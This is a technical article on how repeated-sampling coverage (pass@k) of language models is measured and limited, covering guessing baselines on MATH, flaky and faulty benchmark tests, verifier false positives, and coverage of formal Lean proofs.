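The number of attempts per problem sets a more basic limit. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that with n attempts per problem, the distribution of success counts determines only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, where p is a problem's success rate. Coverage at k attempts depends on powers up to p^k, so when k is greater than n, the data are generally consistent with a range of coverage values. Adding more problems makes the estimates of the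 first n averages more precise but does not provide the averages of higher powers.

One attempt per problem (n = 1), even on a very large number of problems, measures only the average success rate. If that average is 0.27%, every problem might have a rate of 0.27%, or the model might always solve 0.27% of the problems and never solve the rest. Coverage at 10,000 attempts would be nearly 100% in the first case and 0.27% in the second. A second attempt at each problem would distinguish these two cases, but other pairs of cases would still give the same results.

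Singh and Singh calculated the range in which the share of MATH problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts could lie for the two Llama 3 Instruct models, given only 16 or 64 attempts per problem but an unlimited supply of similar problems. They used the released attempts as the reference.

| Model | Unsolved share at 1,000 attempts | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts |
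|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |

With 16 attempts, the top of the range is 183 times the bottom for the smaller model and 2,612 times the bottom for the larger. With 64 attempts, the two ends differ by only 3% to 4%. A real evaluation with 128 problems would be less certain, because the exact distribution of success counts would be unknown.

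Pythia-160M's coverage would be harder to forecast from 16 attempts per problem. Its average success rate is 0.27%, so it would be expected to solve at most five or six of the 128 problems. Any forecast for 10,000 attempts would depend heavily on assumptions about the unsolved problems.

A forecast can be narrower than these ranges because it assumes a particular distribution, and that assumption may be wrong. Singh and Singh fitted a beta distribution to the results expected from 64 attempts per problem. For the 8B model on MATH, the fit predicted that 8.7% of problems would remain unsolved at 1,000 attempts, compared with their estimate of about 6.6% from the full data. For the 70B model on the grade-school word problems in the same release, it predicted 0.001% instead of about 0.2%. The smooth beta distribution did not capture one hard problem, which the model answered correctly only 13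 times in 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other problem more than 20% of the time.

### Problems with a success rate near zero

The proof that a power law in coverage requires a power-law density assumes that no group of problems has a success rate of exactly zero. Bay and Yearick show that if such a group exists, coverage approaches 100% minus the group's share of the benchmark as the number of attempts grows.

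No answer had a probability of exactly zero in the experiment on MATH, but an answer can still be too unlikely to appear in any realistic number of samples. If a correct answer requires ten tokens that the model gives a probability of 1% each, it will appear about once in 10^20 attempts.

The 55 problems that Pythia-160M never solved may include some of this kind, but 10,000 failed attempts at a problem show only that its success rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

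Singh and Singh prove that if a share q of problems is unsolved after n attempts, the expected unsolved share after a larger number k lies between q^(k/n) and q. Taking Pythia-160M's unsolved share of 43% as exact, its coverage could be anywhere from 57% to about 82% at 20,000 attempts, and from 57% to almost 100% at 100,000. The lower figure applies if the unsolved problems have success rates of zero, and the upper one would require all problems to have equal rates. The problems had unequal numbers of correct answers, which rules out the upper extreme but does not determine where in the range the true value lies.

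On harder tasks, a model can fail every attempt at most of the problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, compared with 2 of 128 MATH problems. How these unsolved problems are treated affects the estimated coverage even at 1,000 attempts. Singh and Singh estimate that 71.3% of problems remain unsolved at that point if the success rate on the 87 is exactly zero, and 67.8% if each of the 87 is credited with half a success.

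All eight Pythia models had zero coverage on CodeContests. The formula cannot describe that result, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Brown and colleagues speculate that the Pythia models were trained on less code than the Llama and Gemma models.

### Whether a good fit shows reasoning

The derivation of the power law uses only the success rates, not how an attempt reaches the correct answer, so a good fit is not evidence of reasoning. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) motivates the observed shape with a statistical model of memorisation and reproduces it with a simple generative model.

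A program that ignores the question can produce such a curve too. Suppose that it writes the most common answer most often, the second most common less often, and so on, with the answer at rank r having a probability proportional to r^(−s). Suppose also that the share of problems with that answer is proportional to r^(−t), with s and t both above 1. The problems with success rates below p are those whose answers rank below a certain point on the list, and their share is proportional to p^((t−1)/s). This gives a power law with

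b = (t − 1)/s

If s and t are both 1.4, b is about 0.29, close to the value for Pythia-160M. These numbers are only an illustration, since the answers in MATH may be distributed differently. With these values, such a program would get about 13% of single attempts right, far more than Pythia-160M. If only about one attempt in 50 produced an answer, its single-attempt score would fall to 0.27%, but b would stay the same, and 10,000 attempts would cover about 78% of the problems.

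A program that guesses from a fixed list of answers could reproduce Pythia-160M's coverage curve. The model's success rates on the 128 problems add up to 128 × 0.27%, or about 0.35. The program could therefore match the model's success rate on every problem while always drawing from the same list, and still have about 65% of its attempts left for other answers. This works as long as problems with the same answer have the same success rate. Someone would need the answer key to build the list, so the example does not show that Pythia-160M guesses, but nobody could distinguish the two from their coverage curves.

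The single-attempt score is more informative for a stronger model. A program that ignores the question can score no higher on single attempts than the share of problems that have the most common answer. To match Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 26% on MATH, it would need one answer that is correct for at least 26% of the problems. That is implausible in a benchmark whose answers include both 7 and (1 − √2)/2, so Llama-3-8B-Instruct must be using the question in some way. Pythia-160M's score of 0.27% is too low to support the same conclusion.

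## Correct answers reached by guessing

A program that never reads the question can cover most of MATH if it makes enough guesses. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) compared such a program with the samples that Brown and colleagues had released for 128 MATH problems. The program worked through a fixed list of common answers. Its first 1,000 guesses included the correct answer to 73% of the problems, while Pythia-160M covered 57% with 10,000 attempts.

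### Common answers in MATH

The five most common final answers in the MATH training set are 2, 1, 3, 6 and 5, followed by 4, 8, 0, 12 and 10. The 100 most common answers include negative numbers such as −2 and simple fractions such as 1/2. Integers make up 85% of these 100 answers but only 48.9% of the top 1,000.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten most common answers are correct for 20.6% of the training problems, and the 100 most common for about half. A program that always answered 2 would get 2.69% right, ten times the single-attempt score of Pythia-160M.

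Pythia-160M scores 0.27% on single attempts. A program that picked its answers at random, in proportion to their frequency in the training set, would do better if the test answers have a similar distribution. If a share s of the problems has a certain answer, the program gives that answer with probability s, so the answer adds s² to the program's average score. The ten most common answers have an average share of 2.06%, so together they add at least 10 × 0.0206², or about 0.42%.

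Wang and colleagues also sorted the training answers by their form.

| Form of the answer | Share of training problems |
|---|---|
| Integer from −10 to 10 | 24.4% |
| Other integer from −100 to 100 | 23.0% |
| Larger integer | 16.3% |
| Simple fraction | 7.5% |
| Expression | 20.9% |
| Tuple or list | 3.7% |
| Other | 4.3% |

By one classification, about 56% of MATH problems have answers from a small set of possibilities, such as integers up to 100 and simple fractions. The share falls from 69.2% at the easiest of the five difficulty levels to 45.9% at the hardest. Like reasoning, guessing therefore works best on easy problems, so a model's higher success rate on them is not in itself evidence of reasoning.

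### Blind guesses against model samples

Yona and colleagues ranked the training answers by frequency. For every problem, their program submits the k most common answers as its k attempts. A problem counts as covered if one of them is correct under the grading rules that Brown and colleagues used. This guessing baseline shows how much coverage is possible without reading the question. Yona and colleagues stress that they do not propose it as a way to solve problems.

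The list covers about 93 of the 128 problems (73%), while Pythia-160M covers 73 problems with ten times as many attempts.

To measure what a model adds to guessing, Yona and colleagues define normalised coverage. If C(model) and C(list) are the coverage of the model and the list with the same number of attempts, it is

(C(model) − C(list)) / (1 − C(list))

With 1,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct covers 97% of the problems, which gives

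(0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.89

The list leaves 27% of the problems uncovered, and the model's lead of 24 percentage points is 89% of that, which gives it a score of 0.89. A model that matches the list scores 0, and one that covers every problem scores 1. A model that covers fewer problems than the list has a negative score, and at 1,000 attempts a model that covers none scores −0.73/0.27, or about −2.7.

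All eight Pythia models fall below the list. The table shows three of them alongside the two Llama 3 Instruct models. The Pythia figures are estimates from Brown's fitted curves, and the Llama figures come from Yona and colleagues.

| Model | Coverage with 1,000 attempts | Normalised coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 97% | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 94% | 0.78 |
| Pythia-12B | about 71% | −0.07 |
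| Pythia-1B | about 50% | −0.85 |
| Pythia-160M | about 37% | −1.3 |

Pythia-160M falls further behind the list as the number of attempts grows. With 100 attempts, it covers about 16% of the problems and the list covers about half, which gives a normalised coverage of roughly −0.7. Its ordinary coverage more than doubles between 100 and 1,000 attempts, but its normalised coverage drops to −1.3.

### A few samples followed by guesses

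Yona and colleagues suspected that a model can either solve a problem or do little better than guess. If so, a few samples should be enough to find the answers to the problems it can solve, and blind guesses could replace the rest. They tested this by taking one, five or ten samples from a model and filling the remaining attempts with answers from the top of the list. The table gives their results with ten samples.

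| Model | Total attempts | Samples only | Ten samples, then guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 | 83% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 94% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 100 | 93% | 90% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1,000 | 97% | 91% |

For the 8B model, 90 further samples are no better than 90 guesses. The 70B model reaches 91% coverage with ten samples and 990 guesses, using about 1% of the computation needed for 1,000 samples. According to Brown's fitted curve, its ten samples alone would cover roughly three-quarters of the problems, so guessing adds about 15 percentage points.

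However, the other 990 samples raise the 70B model's coverage from 91% to 97%, which is about eight problems, or two-thirds of those that the mixture misses. Normalised coverage rises from 0.67 to 0.89. The model must have a small but useful chance of solving some problems that it usually fails, so dividing its correct answers into reliable solutions and guesses is too simple.

The list does even better on EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions such as which position a footballer plays. Yona and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of 128 questions from four Gemini and Gemma 2 models. Here they made a separate list of guesses for each type of question. With enough attempts, the lists covered more questions than any of the models did.

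The lists beat the model on the types of question with the fewest different answers and lost on those with the most. The training set has only 52 different answers to questions about playing positions, but 9,608 to questions about people's children.

### The reasoning behind correct answers

A model with coverage below the baseline is not necessarily guessing. It could solve a few hard problems by sound reasoning and fail at many easy ones that have common answers. Yona and colleagues therefore took Pythia-12B, the best model below the baseline, read ten of its solutions that the grading program had marked correct, and found errors in nine.

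In one problem, Josh and Mike live 13 miles apart and cycle towards each other. When they meet, Josh has ridden for twice as long as Mike, at four-fifths of Mike's speed. The question is how far Mike has ridden. Josh's distance is 2 × 4/5 = 8/5 of Mike's, so their combined 13 miles is 13/5 of Mike's distance, and Mike has ridden 5 miles.

Pythia-12B's solution first states that Josh rode 2 · 5 = 10 miles, although nothing in the problem supplies the 5. It then defines Mike's distance as x miles but also gives it as 4x miles, which is a contradiction. It sets 10 = 4x and concludes that x = 5, when the equation gives 2.5. The two distances, 10 and 5 miles, do not add up to 13. The final answer is still 5, and the grading program accepts it.

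Some of the other errors are much smaller. One problem is to calculate √27 rounded up minus √26 rounded down. The solution replaces √26 with √27, which doesn't change the answer because both round down to 5. The only solution without an error multiplies a runner's speed of 9 metres per second by 12 seconds to get 108 metres.

One of the ten solutions, as printed, should not be counted, because it ends with 1729 when the problem asks for the sum of three digits, which is 14. Eight of the other nine are faulty.

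Eight of the nine remaining answers are among the 100 most common in the training set, which also fits the guessing explanation. The ninth is for a problem in which j and k are inversely proportional, j is 42 when k is 56, and the task is to find j when k is 32. The solution wrongly treats j/k as constant but ends with the correct answer, 42 · 56/32 = 73.5. Neither the expression nor its value is a likely blind guess, and all three numbers in the expression come from the problem, so a faulty solution can still be partly based on the question.

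Brown and colleagues had reached a very different result with a stronger model on easier problems. They read 105 solutions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The final answers all matched the reference, and the reasoning was valid in 96 solutions and faulty in six.

The other three solutions were for a problem whose reference answer is wrong. In the problem, a man loses $5 on one horse race, wins $11 on the next, and then loses one and a half times what he won. His average loss is $3.50 per race, but the reference answer is $3 because of an error in calculating the last loss. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the reference answer in 10,000 attempts, so the problem counts as unsolved for that model.

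The two audits are compatible because the share of correct answers that come from reasoning depends on how often reasoning succeeds. Wang and colleagues write a model's success rate on a problem as

p = r + (1 − r)g

where r is the chance of reaching the answer by reasoning and g is the chance of getting it some other way when reasoning fails. The share of correct answers due to reasoning is then r/p. Suppose that g is 2%. If r is 50%, reasoning accounts for 98% of the correct answers. If r is 0.2%, it accounts for only 9%, although the model guesses no better than before.

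A low success rate does not by itself mean that the correct answers are guesses, because g may be even lower. In the GSM8K audit, the reasoning was valid in all 30 solutions to problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved in at least 75% of attempts. It was also valid in 11 of 12 solutions to problems that the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, excluding solutions affected by the wrong reference. Those 12 solutions came from only four problems, so they are weak evidence about hard problems in general.

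### Objections to the comparison

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that 1,000 samples from a model usually contain far fewer than 1,000 different answers, whereas the list never repeats one. They also acknowledge that methods that make samples more varied could do better against the list.

Suppose a program draws each guess at random from the list's top 1,000 answers, with repeats allowed. After 1,000 draws, each answer has about a 63% chance of having come up, so the expected coverage is 0.63 × 73%, or about 46%. After 10,000 draws, nearly every answer has come up and the coverage is about 73%. Pythia-160M covers only about 37% with 1,000 attempts and 57% with 10,000, so repetition does not explain why it covers less than the list. Pythia-12B covers about 71% with 1,000 attempts, far more than the random guesser, so it ranks just below the list only because the list never repeats an answer.

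For contests with a small range of possible answers, a list without repeats is too strict a standard. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are integers from 0 to 999, so a list of 1,000 guesses covers every problem and no model can do better. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports the coverage of a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives it as 27 of 30 problems from the 2024 contest and 23 of 30 from 2025, with 1,024 samples per problem. Random guessing with repeats would cover about 19 of 30, since

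1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 0.64

Random guessing would produce about one correct answer in 1,024 attempts. The Qwen model answered one combinatorics problem correctly once and another three times, so guessing alone could account for both.

Another objection is that the list relies on the MATH training set, which reveals what kinds of answers are likely. Yona and colleagues checked this by guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on instead. Counting did about as well as the list up to about 100 guesses. After that, the list did better because it included common fractions and negative numbers. The 201 integers from −100 to 100 cover 47% of the training problems, by Wang and colleagues' counts. According to the fitted curves, Pythia-160M needs between 2,000 and 3,000 attempts to cover the same share of the 128 test problems.

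The comparison stops at 1,000 attempts, a tenth of the number that Brown and colleagues used. Yona and colleagues maintain that this does not affect their conclusions. It makes no difference for Pythia-160M, whose coverage with 10,000 attempts is still below the list's with 1,000. But according to the fitted curves, the four largest Pythia models reach between 78% and 86% with 10,000 attempts. The list could not supply 10,000 different answers, since the training set has only 7,500 problems. Yona and colleagues do not report its coverage beyond 1,000 guesses, so it is unclear whether the larger models would overtake blind guessing.

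The audit also covered only ten solutions. Nine were faulty, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to nearly 100% for the true share of faulty solutions. The solutions came from Pythia-12B rather than Pythia-160M, although it would be surprising if the much weaker model reasoned better.

The released samples allow a more direct test of how much Pythia-160M uses the question. One could shuffle the reference answers among the 128 problems, so that the attempts at each problem are compared with the answer to a different one, and recalculate the model's coverage. This would not require a list or the training set. If coverage stayed near 57%, the model's success would have little to do with the questions. Yona and colleagues did not run this test.

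Brown and colleagues have not answered the critique in their paper. Its December 2024 version does not discuss guessing baselines, although it appeared two months after Yona and colleagues released their preprint.

### Measures that require repeated success

Requiring more than one correct attempt reduces the effect of lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with five options, ten random guesses have an 89% chance of including the correct answer at least once. The chance that all ten are correct is only about one in ten million, according to *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025). *INFUSER* (2026) avoids the problem by leaving purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons.

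Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They show why it is needed with a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reaches 100% coverage on this set with 8,192 attempts per problem, but random guessing among the 30 values would cover more than 99% with 200. The model's score drops sharply when it must solve a problem in at least 20% of its attempts.

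Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. If G(τ) is the share of problems with a success rate of at least τ, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

Pass@k is a weighted average, over thresholds from 0 to 1, of the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt with probability above the threshold. For k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. As k grows, the weight shifts to thresholds near zero, and the average threshold is 1/(k + 1). At k = 10,000 this is about 0.01%, so pass@10,000 is a poor guide to how many problems a model solves reliably.

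Pythia-160M's single-attempt score limits its Cover@τ, the share of problems on which its success rate is at least τ. The score is the average success rate across all problems, so it must be at least τ × Cover@τ. Since the average is 0.27%, at most 1.35% of the problems can have a success rate of 20% or more. That is at most one of the 128 problems, compared with the 73 that count towards the model's coverage.

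The threshold has to be higher than the success rate of guessing. On a question with four options, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so a threshold of 20% would not exclude it. A threshold also does not exclude a program that always gives the same answer. A program that always answers 2 is right in every attempt at 2.69% of the MATH training problems, so its Cover@τ is 2.69% even at the strictest threshold.

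Such constant answers can also earn marks in human exams. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) examines Vietnamese school-leaving exams that include sets of four true-or-false statements. Giving the same four answers to every set does better than random guessing on 18 of the exams, because true and false answers are not equally common.

### Benchmarks with answers that are hard to guess

Benchmark designers can instead make the correct answer too unusual to guess. A contributor to FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each answer had to be a single exact number with at least about 20 digits. The chance that ten thousand random guesses would include a given 20-digit number is less than one in a quadrillion.

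It is not always possible to find answers that are hard to guess. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues collected 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians for *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). The organisers required questions that a reader with several guesses could not realistically answer without working out the details. They admit this was sometimes hard to achieve, because several questions had only a few possible answers.

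Coverage still rose considerably with repeated sampling on these questions. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, was right in 15% of its attempts but solved 44 of the 100 questions at least once in 20 attempts. It solved 19 of those at most three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right in 52% of attempts and solved 75 questions. Some of the rare successes may have been guesses, but if most of the answers met the guidelines, guessing cannot explain most of the rise. In September 2026, the best newer models solved 91 questions with one attempt each. Weaker models with 20 attempts had already solved two of the four questions that none of the newer models solved.

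Some question formats make a single guess less likely to succeed but do little to prevent success by repeated guessing. *Proof2Hybrid* (2025) uses questions that list several mathematical statements, and the model must identify the correct ones. If two of six statements are correct, there are 15 possible pairs, so a random guess has a 6.7% chance of success, but a program could find the correct pair by trying all 15.

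Getting even a very unusual answer right does not show that the model's reasoning was sound. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that a model can also reach a correct answer through memorisation, pattern-matching or other shortcuts.

To avoid rewarding guesses, other benchmarks grade the argument itself. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad and gives a model credit only if its reasoning steps are correct and relevant. *IMProofBench* (2025) asks for a full proof as the main answer and adds two or three short questions that a program can grade. One example of a short question is whether a statement is true for n = 5, which a model that guessed would get right half the time.

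Grading proofs by hand takes far more work than comparing final answers. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, this is why First Proof, a project in which people check the proofs, releases ten problems at a time, while FrontierMath has hundreds.

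## Coverage where proofs and programs can be checked

A computer can quickly check a proof written in a formal language, or run a program on a set of tests. Repeated sampling is more useful on such tasks when the checks reliably reject wrong attempts.

### What the verifiers check

Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A theorem in Lean is a type, and a proof is a value of that type (Kripner and Straka, 2026, *NanoProof*). Lean's kernel, the core program that everything else relies on, accepts a proof only if its type matches the theorem.

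Most Lean proofs are lists of commands called tactics. A tactic either proves the current goal or replaces it with simpler goals, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Brown and colleagues' prompts include, as an example, the theorem that 9/160 × 100, rounded down, is 5. The first tactic in its proof turns this into the claim that 9/160 × 100 is at least 5 and less than 6. The second splits the claim into two inequalities, and the third proves both by arithmetic.

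A model can get a MATH problem right by guessing the number, but it can't prove a theorem that way. Another theorem in the prompts assumes that v is a third of b × h, that b is 30 and that h is 13/2, and states that v is 65. If this were a MATH problem, any attempt that ended in 65 would pass. In Lean, the theorem already includes the 65, and the model has to write tactics that derive it from the assumptions.

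Luck can still play a part. Some general-purpose tactics prove many easy statements on their own, and a program could try them on every theorem regardless of its content. Kripner and Straka also show a machine-generated proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), in which only three of the 30 tactics were necessary. But a lucky attempt that passes is a valid proof, whereas a lucky guess on MATH gives a correct answer without a valid solution.

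Unit tests are less strict because they check a program's outputs only on selected inputs, so a program that passes may still fail on others. A short guess is still unlikely to pass a good test suite, because the same program has to produce the right output for every test. For example, a program that always prints 2 fails if any test requires a different output.

### Formal proofs and programming contests

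MiniF2F is a collection of competition and undergraduate math problems written in formal languages. Brown and colleagues used the 130 test theorems that restate MATH problems, and sampled 10,000 proofs of each, up to 200 tokens long, from the two Llama 3 Instruct models. They replaced the theorems' names with numbers, because a name might give away how to solve the problem.

With enough attempts, both Llama models covered more MiniF2F theorems than GPT-4o proved with one attempt at each. A user could achieve this coverage, because Lean can pick out the valid proofs. In the same comparison on MATH, the Llama models' correct answers were identified with an answer key, which a user would not have. As on MATH, the 8B model had higher coverage than the 70B model whenever the two used the same amount of compute.

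For CodeContests, the models wrote Python programs for 140 competition problems. Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt per problem to 7.1%, or 10 problems, with 10,000 attempts. About 280 of its 1.4 million programs passed. The same model covered about 93% of the MATH problems with the same number of attempts.

The eight Pythia models each wrote 1.4 million programs for CodeContests, 11.2 million in total, and none of the programs solved a problem. Each model's average success rate is therefore below about 2 in a million, with 95% confidence. Pythia-160M's average success rate on MATH is 2,700 in a million, more than 1,000 times higher.

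Brown and colleagues suggested that the Pythia models had seen less code in training, but they did not test this explanation. The problems are also very hard, and even Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved only 53 of the 140. Brown and colleagues used nucleus sampling here, with a cut-off at 95% of the probability, so the models may have been unable to produce some correct programs.

The zero result also fits the view that many of the Pythia models' correct answers on MATH are guesses, since there is no short list of common programs to guess from. It doesn't prove this, because a model might be able to do some mathematics but not write code. Formal versions of the MATH problems would allow a more direct comparison, but Brown and colleagues did not run the Pythia models on them. Failure there might also just mean that the models had seen too little Lean.

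The CodeContests results also depend on tests that a user would not normally have. Brown and colleagues checked each program against all the benchmark's tests, including private ones, though the models could not see the full set. A contestant sees only a few example tests and has to submit a program to find out whether it passes the rest. Gemma-2B's 7.1% coverage is therefore what someone with the hidden tests could achieve.

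### Fixing software and what it costs

SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real issues from software projects on GitHub. For each issue, the model has to edit the code so that the project's unit tests pass. Brown and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, with Moatless Tools, a program that lets the model search and edit the code. Each attempt is a series of exchanges between the model and Moatless Tools.

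The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% with one attempt. Brown and colleagues chose the temperature, 1.6, by trying four values on 50 issues from the same benchmark, so the 56% may be slightly too high.

"Large Language Monkeys" also compares prices, using Moatless Tools with all three models. The last column of the table gives the total cost divided by the number of issues solved.

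| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved more issues than one attempt by either of the others, for less than a third of the price. The price advantage does not extend to 250 attempts, which would cost $540 at the same price per attempt, or about $3.20 per solved issue. Going from five attempts to 250 solves about 79 more issues, at about $6.70 each.

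These prices cover the models but not the work of running the tests. The comparison also assumes that the user has tests to show which of the five attempts is right. The benchmark has such tests because developers have already fixed its issues. Someone with a new bug may have no test for it, and would then have to choose among the DeepSeek model's attempts in some other way. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet make only one attempt each, so their users don't have to choose.

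### Faults in the tests

Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues had flaky tests, which could pass a solution on one run and fail it on the next. For 30 of the 34, even the benchmark's correct solution sometimes failed. Some tests were flaky only with certain solutions. Two issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The benchmark's solutions sort the items, but some of the model's solutions did not and passed only when the items happened to come out in the right order.

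Repeated sampling makes flaky tests more harmful, because every attempt is another chance for a wrong solution to pass. Suppose wrong solutions to an issue pass 10% of the time. If the model makes 250 wrong attempts and each is tested once, at least one will almost certainly pass. Brown and colleagues ran the flaky tests 11 times on each solution and used the majority result. In this example, that would reduce the chance of any wrong solution passing to about 7%. They also recalculated the results without the 34 issues that had flaky tests and found a similar rise in coverage.

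Large Language Monkeys mainly found the opposite fault in CodeContests, where some tests reject correct programs. The benchmark includes correct Python solutions for 122 problems, and for 35 of these, at least one such solution failed the tests. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. In other cases, a program generated extra tests by altering existing ones, and some of the new inputs broke the problem's rules. For instance, an input might be zero when the rules require a positive number.

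As a result, the benchmark can understate how many problems a model solves. More attempts can partly make up for this, because one may happen to give the particular output the tests expect. Some of the rise in coverage on these problems may therefore come from matching quirks of the tests rather than from solving problems the model had failed before.

### How false positives limit repeated sampling

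If a verifier accepts wrong programs, more attempts can't fix the problem. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, ICLR 2026), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this with HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple programming problems. They used the original unit tests as the verifier, then used the many additional tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out which of the passing programs were correct.

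They used at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model and at least 50 per MBPP problem. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the extended ones. One HumanEval problem, for example, is to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution also converts them to whole numbers, so it turns 2.5 into 2. It passes the original tests because they contain only whole numbers.

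Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a probability t of being correct and a probability f of being a false positive. The user submits the first program that passes, and gives up after n attempts. If the tests accept every correct program, the chance of submitting a correct one is

t/(t + f) × (1 − (1 − t − f)^n)

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 but do not change the first. If t and f are both 1%, the chance cannot exceed 50%.

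The same limit applies to a whole benchmark. A weak model cannot match a single attempt by a strong model, whatever its budget, if

P_strong(correct) > P_weak(correct | passes the tests)

The left side is the strong model's single-attempt accuracy, and the right side is the weak model's accuracy with unlimited attempts if every problem has a program that passes. Stroebl and colleagues found that many weaker models could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

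### When to stop sampling

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if submitting a wrong program does harm. They scored a correct program as 1, a false positive as 0, −1, −2, −4 or −8, and a failure to find any passing program as 0. For each limit on the number of attempts, up to 200, they calculated the average score on HumanEval over 1,000 random orderings of the samples. They applied no penalty for generating more attempts.

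When a false positive cost four times as much as a correct program was worth, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in this comparison. If the cost is c, one more attempt at a problem is worth t − cf on average. This is positive only if

t/(t + f) > c/(1 + c)

At a cost of 4, a passing program must therefore have more than an 80% chance of being correct.

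That chance falls as failed attempts accumulate, because a problem with many failed attempts is more likely to be hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of problems are easy and 87% of attempts at them are correct. The other 42% are hard, and only 13% of attempts at them are correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A passing program is therefore correct 96% of the time on an easy problem but only 37% of the time on a hard one.

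With these numbers, the first attempt has a 56% chance of producing a correct program and an 11% chance of a false positive. With a penalty of 4 for a false positive, the attempt is worth 0.56 − 4 × 0.11 = 0.12. If the first attempt fails the tests, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 42% to 83%. A second attempt would then have a 26% chance of being correct and a 19% chance of being a false positive. It would be worth about −0.5, so it is better to stop after one. With a penalty of 10, even the first attempt is not worth making.

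The best number of attempts varies a lot between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the false positive rate rose sharply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models it rose much more slowly, so far more attempts were worthwhile, especially when false positives did little harm. If false positives do no harm, extra attempts never make the result worse. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference between models, and they had no data on how much harm false positives do in practice.

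The limit for unlimited attempts is an estimate from a finite number of samples. Even with 1,000 attempts per HumanEval problem, the weak model Command Light produced no passing program for many problems. Its accuracy on those problems could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and Stroebl and colleagues show how much this uncertainty affects the results.

Most of the difference between weak and strong models came from problems whose tests were poor. For 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems analyzed, more than 10% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. Better tests would therefore raise the limit. Stroebl and colleagues studied only programming with human-written tests, and did not check whether the models had seen the tests in training. They acknowledge that some HumanEval problems do not specify how to handle unusual inputs, so some false positives may be reasonable solutions.

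### Large-scale sampling of formal proofs

Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as verifiers without false positives. If f is zero, the limit t/(t + f) is 100% for every theorem the model has any chance of proving. More attempts can then only help, though they use more compute.

In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected results for models trained to write Lean proofs and added results for two of their own. The table shows coverage on the 244 test theorems of MiniF2F.

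| Model | Parameters | 32 attempts | Largest number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Preview | 72 billion | 68.9% | 80.7% (8,192) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 7 billion | 75.6% | 82.0% (8,192) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 671 billion | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 8 billion | 84.6% | 90.2% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 32 billion | 88.1% | 92.2% (8,192) |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 4 billion | 86.1% | 89.8% (2,048) |
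| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 32 billion | 89.8% | 93.0% (2,048) |

Coverage rises much more slowly here than for Pythia-160M on MATH. With 256 times as many attempts, the first five models proved only 26% to 38% of the theorems they had left unproved after 32 attempts. If the unproved share followed a power law between the two points, the exponent would be between about 0.05 and 0.09, compared with 0.28 for Pythia-160M.

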